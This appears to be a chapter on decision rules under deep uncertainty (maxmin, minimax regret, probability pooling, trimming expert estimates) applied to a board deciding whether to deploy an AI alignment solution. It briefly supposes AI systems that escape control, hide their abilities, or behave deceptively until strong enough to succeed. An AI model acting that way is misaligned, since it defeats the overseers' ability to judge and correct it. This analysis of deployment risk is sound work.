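Advocates of exploratory modelling for AI governance have proposed simulating governments, companies and users as separate agents, then testing candidate policies in tens of thousands of futures to find combinations that give acceptable results across them. The proposals list uncertainties, such as the pace of AI progress, and policies a government might try, but they do not include a working model. To build one, somebody would have to specify how a powerful AI system behaves when it can escape control. Experts disagree about this,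 and running the simulation more times would not settle the disagreement.

Policy analysts can also look for robust options without a simulation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues start from uncertainty about whether automated AI research will prove dangerous and whether slowing it would do more good than harm. They keep only measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely, such as giving the government more information about automated research and improving its ability to respond. The board may never need to settle on a value for p to make preparations like these. It is harder to make deploying a very powerful system low-regret, because the loss if the solution is unsound is the same however little the preparations cost.

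## Which probabilities and which states belong in the range

Before a board can apply maxmin expected utility or minimax regret, someone has to set the probability range. With the running example's payoffs, a board using maxmin rejects if the highest estimate it admits is above 0.091, and a board using the midpoint rule rejects if that estimate is above about 0.18. The number of experts who gave lower figures makes no difference, so the argument about p becomes an argument about whose estimates to admit.

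### Drawing the line

Suppose a board asks ten experts about a proposed alignment solution, and they put p at 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5.

The simplest policy is to admit every sincere estimate. The board then doesn't have to judge anybody's competence, but the range can only widen as the board asks more people. Suppose 1% of the field would give a figure above 0.091. The board's chance of hearing such a figure is about 10% if it asks ten people at random and 95% if it asks 300. Under maxmin, a board that consults widely enough will almost always reject.

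Including every probability that the evidence allows is no better. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) describes an urn of black and white balls from which someone has drawn a ball a million times, replacing it each time, and got black half the time. Strictly speaking, this result is compatible with any chance of black except 0 and 1. Nobody would use a range that wide, so a chooser has to narrow it by judgement.

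One mechanical way to cut is to trim the extremes:

| Estimates the board drops | Range | Maxmin | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 to 0.5 | Reject | Reject |
| The highest and the lowest | 0.005 to 0.15 | Reject | Accept |
| The two highest and the two lowest | 0.01 to 0.05 | Accept | Accept |

The verdict depends on how much the board trims, and there is no obvious right amount. Trimming also discards an estimate because few people share it, even though the dissenter may be the only one who has found the flaw. If more than half of the experts put p above p\*, a maxmin board that trims both ends equally would not accept the solution, however much it trimmed.

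A plausibility cut-off selects estimates by the reasons for them instead of their popularity. For sampled data, statisticians can set the cut-off with a confidence level. In an example from *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013), tests of a reactor component might give a failure probability between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95% confidence level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99% level. Rival theories of how powerful AI systems behave don't come with confidence levels. A board could leave out any theory it thinks has less than a 5% chance of being right, but if it can assign probabilities to theories, it can use them to average the theories' estimates and doesn't need a range.

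The board might instead admit only people with good forecasting records, but a good record is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. If the correct figure had been 1%, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none. It would take about 300 such events, with none happening, to provide strong evidence against a tenfold error. A forecast of human extinction also can't be scored as too low, because no one would be left to score it if extinction happened.

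*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests a more useful check, which is to compare the rate of smaller, more common disasters that a risk estimate implies with the rate observed. An expert who puts p at 0.001 could predict how often less powerful systems will exceed their authority. This can expose an optimist whose theory predicts too few accidents, but it is a weaker test of a pessimist who expects a deceptive system to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed.

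### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Brian Hill argues that no single range suits every decision. In his *confidence approach*, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a chooser needs in a belief before relying on it. The philosopher Richard Bradley has also defended a version of this approach.

Hill's 2013 paper begins with a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes "at most one in 100,000" as a fair summary of the chance that the fumes reach the fields, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a developer proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen is as likely to reach neighbouring farms as the fumes were, but the governor thinks both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger, and now hesitates.

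Expected value, maxmin and minimax regret give the governor no reason to hesitate, because multiplying the gain and the loss by a thousand leaves p\* unchanged. Hill thinks it is reasonable for the governor to hesitate, because an estimate can be good enough for a factory but not for something a thousand times as serious.

To turn this into a rule, Hill replaces the single range with a set of nested ranges, which he calls a *confidence ranking*. He compares the ranges to nested groups in a scientific community, from the leading figures to all professors to all active researchers. The larger the group that holds a claim unanimously, the more confidence the claim deserves. A *cautiousness coefficient* assigns one of the ranges to each level of stakes, and the chooser applies an ordinary rule, such as maxmin, to that range.

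Suppose an urn holds a million balls, of which at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. Advisers who haven't been able to count them estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 if a ball drawn at random is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. The governor trusts the advisers for this bet, so the worst-case chance of red is 0.00001. The bet's expected value is then at least $9,989.90, and the governor takes it. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. For this one the governor relies only on what is certain, so the worst-case chance of red is 0.01. The expected value in that case is −$100,000, and the governor declines the bet.

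For the proposed alignment solution, let the inner range be 0.01 to 0.05, which covers the middle six experts' estimates, and the outer range be 0.001 to 0.5, which covers all ten. The payoffs are +1 and −10, as before.

| Range | Lowest expected value of accepting | Maxmin | Midpoint rule | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | +0.45 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | −4.5 | Reject | Reject | Either |

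The board's choice of range can depend on the size of the stakes, even when the ratio of loss to gain and the experts' opinions stay the same. If a unit is worth $1 million and the worst outcome is a $10 million loss, the board might reasonably use the inner range and accept. If the worst outcome is human extinction, it would use the outer range and, under maxmin, reject.

Hill's approach has the advantage of separating beliefs from caution. Under ordinary maxmin, a board that uses a range of 0.01 to 0.05 might know something that rules out higher figures, or it might just be less cautious than other boards, and an outsider can't tell which. In Hill's scheme, the experts supply the nested ranges and the policymaker decides how much confidence the decision needs. Two boards could then see that they agree about the science and differ only in caution.

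But the approach does little to narrow the range for decisions that might end in extinction. No stakes are higher, so a cautious board will use the widest range in the ranking. If the outermost group is the whole scientific community, as in Hill's comparison, the board must again include everyone's probabilities.

The approach also has difficulty when a large decision is divided into small ones. A thousand copies of the governor's small bet, all on the same draw, add up to the large bet that the governor refused, yet each looks acceptable when considered separately. Hill shows that choosers who follow the approach never commit themselves to bets that lose for certain, but that result does not cover this case, because the large bet usually wins. A developer could exploit this difficulty by asking permission for a thousand small expansions of a system instead of one deployment. To prevent this,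 the board would have to count the stakes of the whole series from the start.

The board must also decide whether to assign stakes to each act or to the whole choice. In the 2013 version, each act's stakes depend on its own worst consequence. If rejecting could at worst lead to something bad but short of extinction, the board would judge accepting by the outer range and rejecting by a narrower one, so remote dangers would count only against accepting. Hill's other version avoids this by assigning one level of stakes to the whole choice.

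### The floor under low estimates

Very low estimates face a separate objection. Suppose the developers present an argument that p is one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure is really the probability of catastrophe *if the argument holds*. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument holds) × P(it holds) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(it is flawed).

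Suppose that 1% of such arguments contain a serious flaw, and that a flawed one leaves a 10% risk. Then the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would be practically the same if the argument implied one in a billion, or that catastrophe was impossible.

These percentages are only illustrative, but serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can happen even when people try hard to avoid them. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

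Safety arguments have failed too. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists argued that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a particle that would destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had run for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the opposite. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

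The Large Hadron Collider in Europe later prompted the same debate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper responds that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, which it puts at roughly one in 10 or one in 100.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that unknown errors in an argument could mean the danger is smaller rather than larger, but when the argument puts the risk at one in a million, there is little room for it to be lower. They also allow for errors in their own corrections. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, they correct it to one in a million, and there is a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

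Independent arguments can lower the floor. If two arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be one in 10,000. With the same 10% risk if both failed, the floor would drop to about one in 100,000. But arguments about alignment may share a weak point, such as the assumption that a system isn't hiding its abilities. If there were a 0.2% chance that this assumption was false and invalidated both arguments, the floor could not go below about one in 5,000.

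The 10% is the hardest number to defend. A flawed safety argument leaves the board with roughly the estimate it had before hearing the argument, because the flaw doesn't make the system dangerous. Experts already disagreed about that estimate. Someone who would put p at 0.5 without the argument gets a floor of 0.005, while someone who would put it at 0.01 gets 0.0001.

The same calculation can lower the top of the range. With the running example's payoffs, an expert who started at 0.5 should favour accepting once the chance of a flaw falls below about 18%, since 0.18 × 0.5 is about 0.09. The floor therefore does little to block acceptance when p\* is 0.091. The floor matters far more to someone who counts a million years of future generations and has a p\* of one in a million, because no realistic safety argument is reliable enough to get p that low. It also matters to a board that pools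 log-odds, since it stops one very confident optimist from pulling the pooled estimate towards zero.

### States that nobody has listed

A range of probabilities covers only the states in the payoff table. Helgeson explains that decision theory normally starts from a table in which somebody has already listed the acts and divided everything that might happen into states. Rules for deep uncertainty relax the demand for precise probabilities but still assume such a table.

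Neither maxmin nor minimax regret can take account of a state that nobody has thought of. The state has no payoffs, so the board can't identify it as the worst case under maxmin or compare the acts in it to calculate regret. For example, suppose the proposed solution works perfectly and the developer uses its obedient system to seize power. In the table, this falls under a sound solution, worth +1.

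If the board uses the inner range, accepting is worth at least +0.45. Let u be the chance of an unlisted outcome as bad as −10. Accepting remains better than rejecting only if

(1 − u) × 0.45 − 10u > 0,

or u is below about 4.3%. This assumes that rejecting brings no unpleasant surprises. If it carried the same chance of an equally bad one, the two would cancel and the board would still accept. So what matters is whether deployment opens up more unknown dangers than waiting does. It probably does for a new and very powerful system, but no rule for handling ranges can establish that.

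Helgeson describes planners who avoid part of the problem by defining states by their results. In a study of Boston's water supply, Casey Brown and colleagues set a standard that the reservoirs should meet demand in at least 95% of years. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the system to fall short. This divides all possible future climates into two groups, according to whether the water supply would meet the standard.

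A board could similarly define its states as "accepting turns out acceptably" and "accepting turns out unacceptably". The second state would then include any unimagined disaster, whatever caused it. But it would cover such different outcomes that a single loss of −10 would represent them poorly. The experts would also still have to estimate its probability, and if they did so by adding up the dangers they could think of, they would again leave out the unimagined ones.

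### Turning stories into numbers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose a way to move events from the third group into the second before they happen.

They take their model from a US programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and a specified amount of radioactive caesium, and told insurers which way the wind was blowing. The insurers had to estimate their losses, even though no such attack had ever happened.

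For AI, Carpenter and colleagues would have an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then judge how often to expect such an event and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to the running total, publish it and start on another story.

The expected loss from each kind of event is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. If underwriters expected an event once in 200 years and put the damage at $400 billion, it would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically would notice only some of these risks. If she noticed a quarter of them, she would on average miss $1.5 billion of that $2 billion.

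Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work separately, so that the underwriters can treat a vivid story sceptically. They also want stories to include points where someone could have prevented the disaster, which may be as useful as the numbers.

The proposal is an untried mathematical model that assumes the underwriters' errors in estimating damage average out to zero. That may be roughly right for car bombs, but for human extinction, underwriters would have no claims data to learn from and would never have to pay for a bad estimate. Each detailed story is also improbable. A story with five steps, each with a 10% chance given the steps before it, has a probability of one in 100,000, so somebody must judge how many similar stories it represents.

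The method still leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what remains. They add that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions humans had not imagined and prepared for, which is a reason to keep some of the stories private.

### Estimates as weapons

If one extreme estimate can decide the outcome, people have a reason to supply one. An expert who sincerely puts p at 0.03 but opposes deployment for other reasons could say 0.5. Under maxmin, no number of honest estimates from colleagues would offset that answer. Under the midpoint rule, a supporter of deployment could reply with an estimate of zero, but this would raise the highest tolerable estimate only from 0.181 to 0.182.

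Trimming makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. When the board drops the two highest of its ten estimates, the top of the range is 0.05. If the expert at 0.03 says 0.5 instead, the top of the trimmed range becomes 0.15, and a maxmin board rejects. Averaging isn't safe either. The ten estimates average about 0.08, which means accepting, but if the expert at 0.15 said 0.3, the average would be about 0.095. The median would hardly move, but a board that used it would ignore sincere extreme estimates as well as strategic ones.

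Carpenter and colleagues consider a related case, in which an inflated estimate for one scenario pushes the total risk over a threshold and triggers a ban. Their model suggests this is more likely early on, when the total is based on few scenarios. They rely on sceptical underwriters to prevent it.

A person can exaggerate the loss instead of the probability. With a gain of 1, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million makes the expected value of accepting about −9. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem has little to do with AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This reply is fair for the published survey figures, but it wouldn't cover a well-tested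 solution whose critics could point only to a remote possibility.

The obvious defence is to let somebody exclude bad estimates, but that power can be abused in the same way. An opponent can get a maxmin board to reject by adding an expert whose estimate is 0.15 or 0.5, and a developer who can disqualify both experts can get it to accept. The developer may not even need to lie, because most high estimates of a new danger rest on judgement and are easy to dismiss as unscientific.

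*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgements. When a decision can't wait, there is nothing better to use. The paper discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching it. They had no large statistical trials to draw on, so a rule that admitted only estimates with a firm statistical basis would have excluded their judgement.

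A board can make both kinds of abuse harder by asking for the reasoning behind each estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another, as devil's advocate, tries to demonstrate the danger, and that the two teams criticise each other in turn. The board can also fix its rules for admitting estimates before it sees any. But many prominent researchers have already said publicly how dangerous they think AI is, so whoever writes the rules will have a good idea of which estimates the rules would admit.

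## Which verdicts survive when the estimates change

A board that has settled on a range of estimates still needs a rule for using it. For a plain choice between accepting and rejecting, though, the rules differ less than their names suggest. If rejecting is worth a fixed 0, most of them come down to taking a single number, treating it as p, and accepting if it is below the break-even probability p\*. With a as the lowest estimate and b as the highest, the numbers are:

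| Rule | Number to compare with p\* | Its value for 0.001 to 0.5 | Largest loss at which the board accepts, if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome maximin | 1 | 1 | None |
| Maxmin expected utility | b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimax expected regret | b / (1 + b − a) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Minimax regret | (a + b) / 2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Plain average of two experts | (a + b) / 2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Log-odds average of two experts | from the geometric mean of the odds | 0.031 | 32 |

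The last column shows how the verdicts change with the valuation. With a gain of 1, p\* is 1 / (1 + L), so a board that uses the number m accepts when L is below (1 − m) / m. At the running example's loss of 10, only the log-odds board accepts. At a loss of 2.5, the minimax-regret board would accept too, but the maxmin board would still reject. The choice of rule hardly matters at the two extreme valuations. When p\* is 0.97, every board in the table accepts except the one using outcome maximin, and when p\* is one in a million, they all reject.

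Some other rules also compare p\* with a single value of p. Bewley's inertia rule uses b if the status quo is to leave the system off. Hurwicz's rule, applied to expected values, uses a point between a and b that depends on its weight. Starr's domain criterion favours whichever act wins in more of the futures, so it uses the median p. The median is 0.25 if the analysts sample p evenly and 0.022 if they sample its logarithm evenly. This difference in sampling is why accepting won 18% of futures on the first scale and 73% on the second.

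E-admissibility and maximality use both ends of the range. They require accepting at any loss below 1 and rejecting at any loss above 999, and they permit either in between. Robust satisficing with a fixed minimum doesn't fit this pattern, because its verdict can depend on whether the board finds the present situation acceptable.

### Moving the estimates

The next table applies the rules to four ranges, with the payoffs back at +1 and −10 and p\* at 0.091.

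| Rule | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.000001 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.15 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome maximin | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Maxmin expected utility | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Minimax expected regret | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Minimax regret | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Log-odds average | Accept (0.031) | Accept (0.001) | Accept (0.013) | Accept (0.007) |
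| E-admissibility, maximality | Either | Either | Either | Accept |

In the second column the optimist is a thousand times more confident. This doesn't affect maxmin and barely affects minimax regret, whose midpoint moves from 0.2505 to 0.25. The log-odds average falls by a factor of about 30, but its verdict stays the same only because it was already "accept". If the loss were 100, with p\* at 0.0099, the optimist's new estimate would switch the log-odds board from rejecting to accepting.

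Log-odds pooling seems to overreact when the optimist's estimate falls from 0.001 to one in a million. On the optimist's own view, the change raises the value of accepting only from +0.989 to almost exactly +1. When the pessimist's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.15, the value of accepting on that view rises from −4.5 to −0.65. A board that cares about consequences ought to pay more attention to the second change. A defender of log-odds pooling could answer that nobody goes from 0.001 to one in a million without learning something, and that the board should learn it too. This is right if the optimist has new evidence to show. But safety arguments contain errors too often for an estimate of one in a million to deserve much trust on its own.

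### A factor of two

Under maxmin the board accepts when b is below p\*. Under minimax regret it accepts when (a + b) / 2 is below p\*, which is the same as

b < 2p\* − a.

If the lowest estimate is small enough to ignore, the limit is 2p\*. In the running example the two limits are 0.091 and 0.181, so the boards disagree only when the highest admitted estimate falls between them. That gap is a tenth of the distance from 0.001 to 1 on a logarithmic scale.

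The choice of experts and the size of the loss matter more than the choice of rule. Trimming the list of ten experts lowered the top of the range from 0.5 to 0.15 and then to 0.05, a factor of ten in all. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 cuts p\* by a factor of nine. Two boards with the same estimates and payoffs but different rules will therefore agree more often than two boards that use the same rule but include different experts.

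The factor of two depends on some of the example's simplifications. If rejecting is dangerous too, the two rules' thresholds are closer together. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe after a rejection is between 0.01 and 0.2, and that this chance and p can vary independently. The maxmin board then accepts if b is below 0.27, and the minimax-regret board accepts if b is below about 0.37, which is only 1.4 times as high.

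A dispute about the gain pushes them apart. Suppose some people think a sound solution is worth 1 and others think it is worth 5. The maxmin board uses the lower figure and still rejects if b is above 0.091. The minimax-regret board compares the worst shortfall from accepting, which occurs if the gain is 1 and p is 0.5, with the worst shortfall from rejecting, which occurs if the gain is 5 and p is 0.001:

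- accepting falls short by at most 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5;
- rejecting falls short by at most 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 10 = 4.985.

So it accepts, even though one of its experts puts the chance of catastrophe at one half. When the lowest estimate is negligible, the ratio between the two limits is 1 + (highest gain / lowest gain), which is 6 in this case.

A dispute about the loss has no such effect, because the highest estimate of the loss sets the limit under both rules. If the estimates range from 10 to 100, the limit is 0.0099 under maxmin and about 0.02 under minimax regret. An opponent of deployment can therefore influence either board by claiming an enormous loss, while a supporter who claims an enormous gain can influence only the minimax-regret board.

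### A worse state

The payoff table has a single bad outcome, but some people worry about outcomes they consider worse than extinction, such as permanent mass suffering. Suppose the board's range is 0.001 to 0.05, where maxmin and minimax regret both favour accepting, and somebody adds a third state in which accepting leads to a loss of 1,000.

Let u be the highest credible probability of this state, with zero as the lowest. The lowest expected value of accepting becomes

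0.45 × (1 − u) − 1,000u.

The maxmin board now rejects if u is above about one in 2,200. The minimax-regret board rejects if u is above about one in 700, because it tolerates an expected loss of up to 0.989, the most it could forgo by rejecting. Both boards used to accept by a comfortable margin, but their verdicts now depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. By contrast, a board that pools log-odds would ignore the new state entirely if one expert said it was impossible and nobody was certain it would occur, because the pooled probability would be zero.

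### A third option

With two experts, minimax regret and plain averaging give the same verdict only because there are two options. Adding a third, reckless option with a loss of 60 makes the minimax-regret board accept the ordinary solution. The averaging board still rejects it, since at p = 0.2505 the reckless option is worth −0.04 and accepting is worth −1.76.

The rules can also disagree about more sensible options. One example uses the range from 0.001 to 0.15 and two earlier proposals: a limited release, with a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 6, and the strict review, which approves 50% of sound solutions and 4% of unsound ones.

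| Options | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Accept, reject or limited release | Reject | Limited release | Accept | Accept |
| Accept, reject or strict review | Strict review | Strict review | Strict review | Accept |

In the middle row, three boards with the same information make three different choices. The minimax-regret board chooses the limited release because it never falls more than 0.5 short of the best act, while accepting can fall 0.65 short and rejecting 0.99. But no value of p makes the limited release the best option. Anderson and Zachary construct a similar case with three scenarios, in which no set of probabilities would justify the minimax choice. They use it to argue against the common claim that treating every scenario alike amounts to giving them equal probability.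 The limited release is also a poor compromise here, because a coin toss between full acceptance and rejection gains as much on average if the solution is sound and loses less if it is unsound.

The first three boards all prefer the strict review, even though some would otherwise have accepted and others rejected. Throughout the range, the review is better than rejecting, and at the top it is far better than accepting. Finding a better option therefore settles a disagreement that choosing a better rule could not. All of this assumes that the review lets through only 4% of unsound solutions.

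### Is a stable verdict a good one?

A verdict that stays the same when the estimates change has two advantages. Manski argues that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions invite sharp disputes. A stable verdict is also harder for a strategic expert to manipulate.

A board that always rejects has a perfectly stable verdict but can't learn from evidence. Schwarz gives an extreme example of this problem in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. You and a friend find a discarded plastic bag in a park. Your friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you pay a penny. Under outcome maximin you must refuse, and no information about what people leave in parks would change that unless it completely ruled out the tetrahedron.

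One way to measure responsiveness is by how strong the evidence must be to change the verdict. Suppose every expert agrees that a result is k times as likely if the solution is sound as if it is unsound. The first column below gives the k that would lead a board starting from the range 0.001 to 0.5 to accept. The second column gives the strength of bad news, meaning a result that is more likely if the solution is unsound, that would lead a board starting from the range 0.001 to 0.05 to reject.

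| Rule | Good news needed to accept | Bad news needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome maximin | No amount is enough | Already rejects |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10 | 1.9 |
| Minimax regret | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Plain average (pooled before the news) | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Log-odds average | Already accepts | 14 |
| E-admissibility, maximality (to *require* the act) | 10 | 100 |

A sound solution is eight times as likely as an unsound one to pass the lenient review (80% against 10%), so a pass would persuade the minimax-regret board but not the maxmin board. For the strict review, a sound solution is 12.5 times as likely to pass, which would be enough to persuade both boards.

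The maxmin board needs strong evidence to accept a solution but only weak evidence to reverse that decision. This is reasonable caution before deployment, but it may be useless afterwards, because the board may no longer be able to withdraw the system when bad news comes. The permissive rules have a very wide gap between the two thresholds. A board that accepted at the start could still keep to its decision after bad news of strength 50 without breaking the rule.

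These figures assume that the experts agree on what the evidence means. If the pessimist thinks that a deceptive system would pass the strict review 40% of the time, a pass lowers that expert's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.44. Neither the maxmin board nor the minimax-regret board then changes its verdict, and the quality of the tests matters more than the choice between these two rules.

### What every rule has to give up

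One can list the conditions that a good rule should meet and look for a rule that meets them all, instead of testing rules on examples. Milnor (1951) took this approach in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND research memorandum about choices without probabilities, where the chooser faces an indifferent "nature". He published a fuller version in 1954. None of the familiar rules met all of his conditions.

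Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a sharper result from conditions close to Milnor's. No possible rule can meet all five of these:

- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** adding another option doesn't change how X compares with Y.
- **Dominance:** if X is at least as good as Y in every state and better in one, X is better.
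- **Symmetry:** if X and Y are the only options and differ only by swapping the results of two states, neither of which seems likelier, they are equally good.
- **Splitting:** dividing one state into two duplicates doesn't change how X compares with Y.

The proof takes only one table.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Z** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

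When X and Y are the only options and states 2 and 3 are treated as one state, X yields 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, while Y yields 1 and 2. By symmetry, X and Y are equally good. Splitting the combined state in two doesn't change this, and neither does adding Z. Y and Z are also equally good, because they differ only by a swap of states 1 and 3. By transitivity, X and Z must then be equally good. But by dominance Z is better than X, because it yields as much in states 1 and 3 and more in state 2.

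Each rule avoids the contradiction by violating at least one condition. Outcome maximin and Hurwicz's rule violate dominance because they rate X and Z as equal, since the two have the same best and worst results. Also comparing the next-worst results would fix this, but Gustafsson points out that it violates splitting instead. Minimax regret violates both dominance and independence.

The remaining classic rule, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state equal probability and maximises expected value. It fails the splitting test because its verdict can change when one state is divided into several. With one sound state and one unsound state, a board using this rule would set p at 0.5 and reject the running example's solution. If the developer instead listed eleven ways for the solution to be sound and one for it to be unsound, p would fall to 1/12, or about 0.083, and the board would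 accept.

TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides for policy analysts, lists splitting among the conditions that all the classic rules meet, but Gustafsson's work shows that Laplace's rule doesn't meet it. The slides recommend Laplace's rule anyway, on the grounds that in policy analysis independence matters a great deal and splitting "not at all". They give moderate importance to a further condition, that adding the same bonus or penalty to every option in one state shouldn't change the choice. Outcome maximin fails this too. Suppose that some misfortune lowers the payoff by 20 whatever the board does, but strikes only if the solution is sound. Accepting now yields −19 if the solution is sound and −10 if it isn't, while rejecting yields −20 or 0, so a board using outcome maximin switches from rejecting to accepting.

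These results are less troubling for a board that has a probability range. If estimates of the probability of failure run from 0.001 to 0.5, no expert considers failure more likely than success and most consider it less likely, so the board has no reason to treat "sound" and "unsound" as interchangeable. The proof requires that symmetry, so it doesn't apply. Minimax regret still violates independence when the board uses a range.

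A further result, which goes back to Hurwicz, applies to boards that refuse to weigh the states at all. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that anyone who accepts transitivity, symmetry, splitting and a weaker form of dominance must judge each option only by its best and worst outcomes. Suppose two deployment plans both score +1 if all goes well and −10 if the system causes a catastrophe, but in a middle case one leads to a minor accident (−1) and the other to a disaster (−9). Under those four conditions, the board must rate the plans equal. The post's author favours something like Hurwicz's approach for other purposes but now thinks considering only the two extremes is too restrictive.

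Schwarz concludes that every rule for choosing without probabilities is terrible, which helps to explain why rational people always have at least vague probabilities. Gustafsson would rather give up splitting and find a principled way to divide up the states, perhaps treating two states as different only if some *possible* option has different outcomes in them. Schwarz thinks this would go badly wrong. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must bet on whether the next one will be black. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black, so a chooser who gives each way equal weight should bet against black. A board that counted the ways an AI system might fail would make the same mistake, because 3,000 clean tests would not change its count.

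### Comparisons in water, energy and climate planning

Planners of reservoirs, flood defences and energy systems have compared similar rules on practical problems, usually calling them *robustness metrics*. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, set out to explain why eleven of these metrics sometimes rank the same plans differently. They break each metric into three steps:

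1. Decide what to measure in each scenario: performance itself, regret, or whether the plan meets a set standard.
2. Choose which scenarios count, such as the worst one, the best and the worst, or all of them.
3. Combine the results into one score, for example by averaging them or by penalising variation.

Two metrics should usually rank a pair of plans the same way if they are calculated in similar steps, or if one plan beats the other fairly consistently across the scenarios. McPhail and colleagues tested this on water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine, and report that the results confirmed it.

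Metrics should disagree on the running example, because accepting beats rejecting by 0.989 in the most favourable case and loses by 4.5 in the least favourable. A metric's verdict therefore depends heavily on which cases it uses. Maxmin and minimax regret both use only the worst case and differ only in the first step, which helps explain why they stay within a factor of two of each other.

McPhail and colleagues also expect minimax regret to agree closely with a variant that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum. In the running example, if the analysts sample p evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile of regret is 1.95 for accepting and 0.98 for rejecting, so the board still rejects. But at the 80th percentile the figures are 0.59 and 0.96, so the board accepts.

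McPhail and colleagues go too far when they say that if one plan does better than another in every scenario, every metric ranks them the same way. The strict review was better than outright rejection at every p in the range, yet the two tied when the board required only an expected value of at least 0. A metric that penalises variation heavily enough could even rank rejection, which is worth exactly 0 everywhere, above the review, which is worth between 0.05 and 0.5. McPhail and colleagues themselves note that a metric combining the average with the variance doesn't always rise when performance improves.

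Earlier comparisons of decision rules had mixed results. In 2007 Robert Lempert and Myles Collins found that maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule and robust decision making led to similar choices. In 2015 Jonathan Herman and colleagues compared two metrics based on regret with two based on satisficing. They found that the choice of metric could change the preferred plan considerably, though the two regret metrics tended to agree. In 2016 Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti compared maximin, its optimistic opposite *maximax*, Hurwicz's rule, minimax regret and Laplace's rule. They warned that a metric that doesn't match the decision-maker's preferences can lead planners to underestimate how well a system will perform. The more recent climate study by Rennels and colleagues found that minimax regret and averaging led to very different policies.

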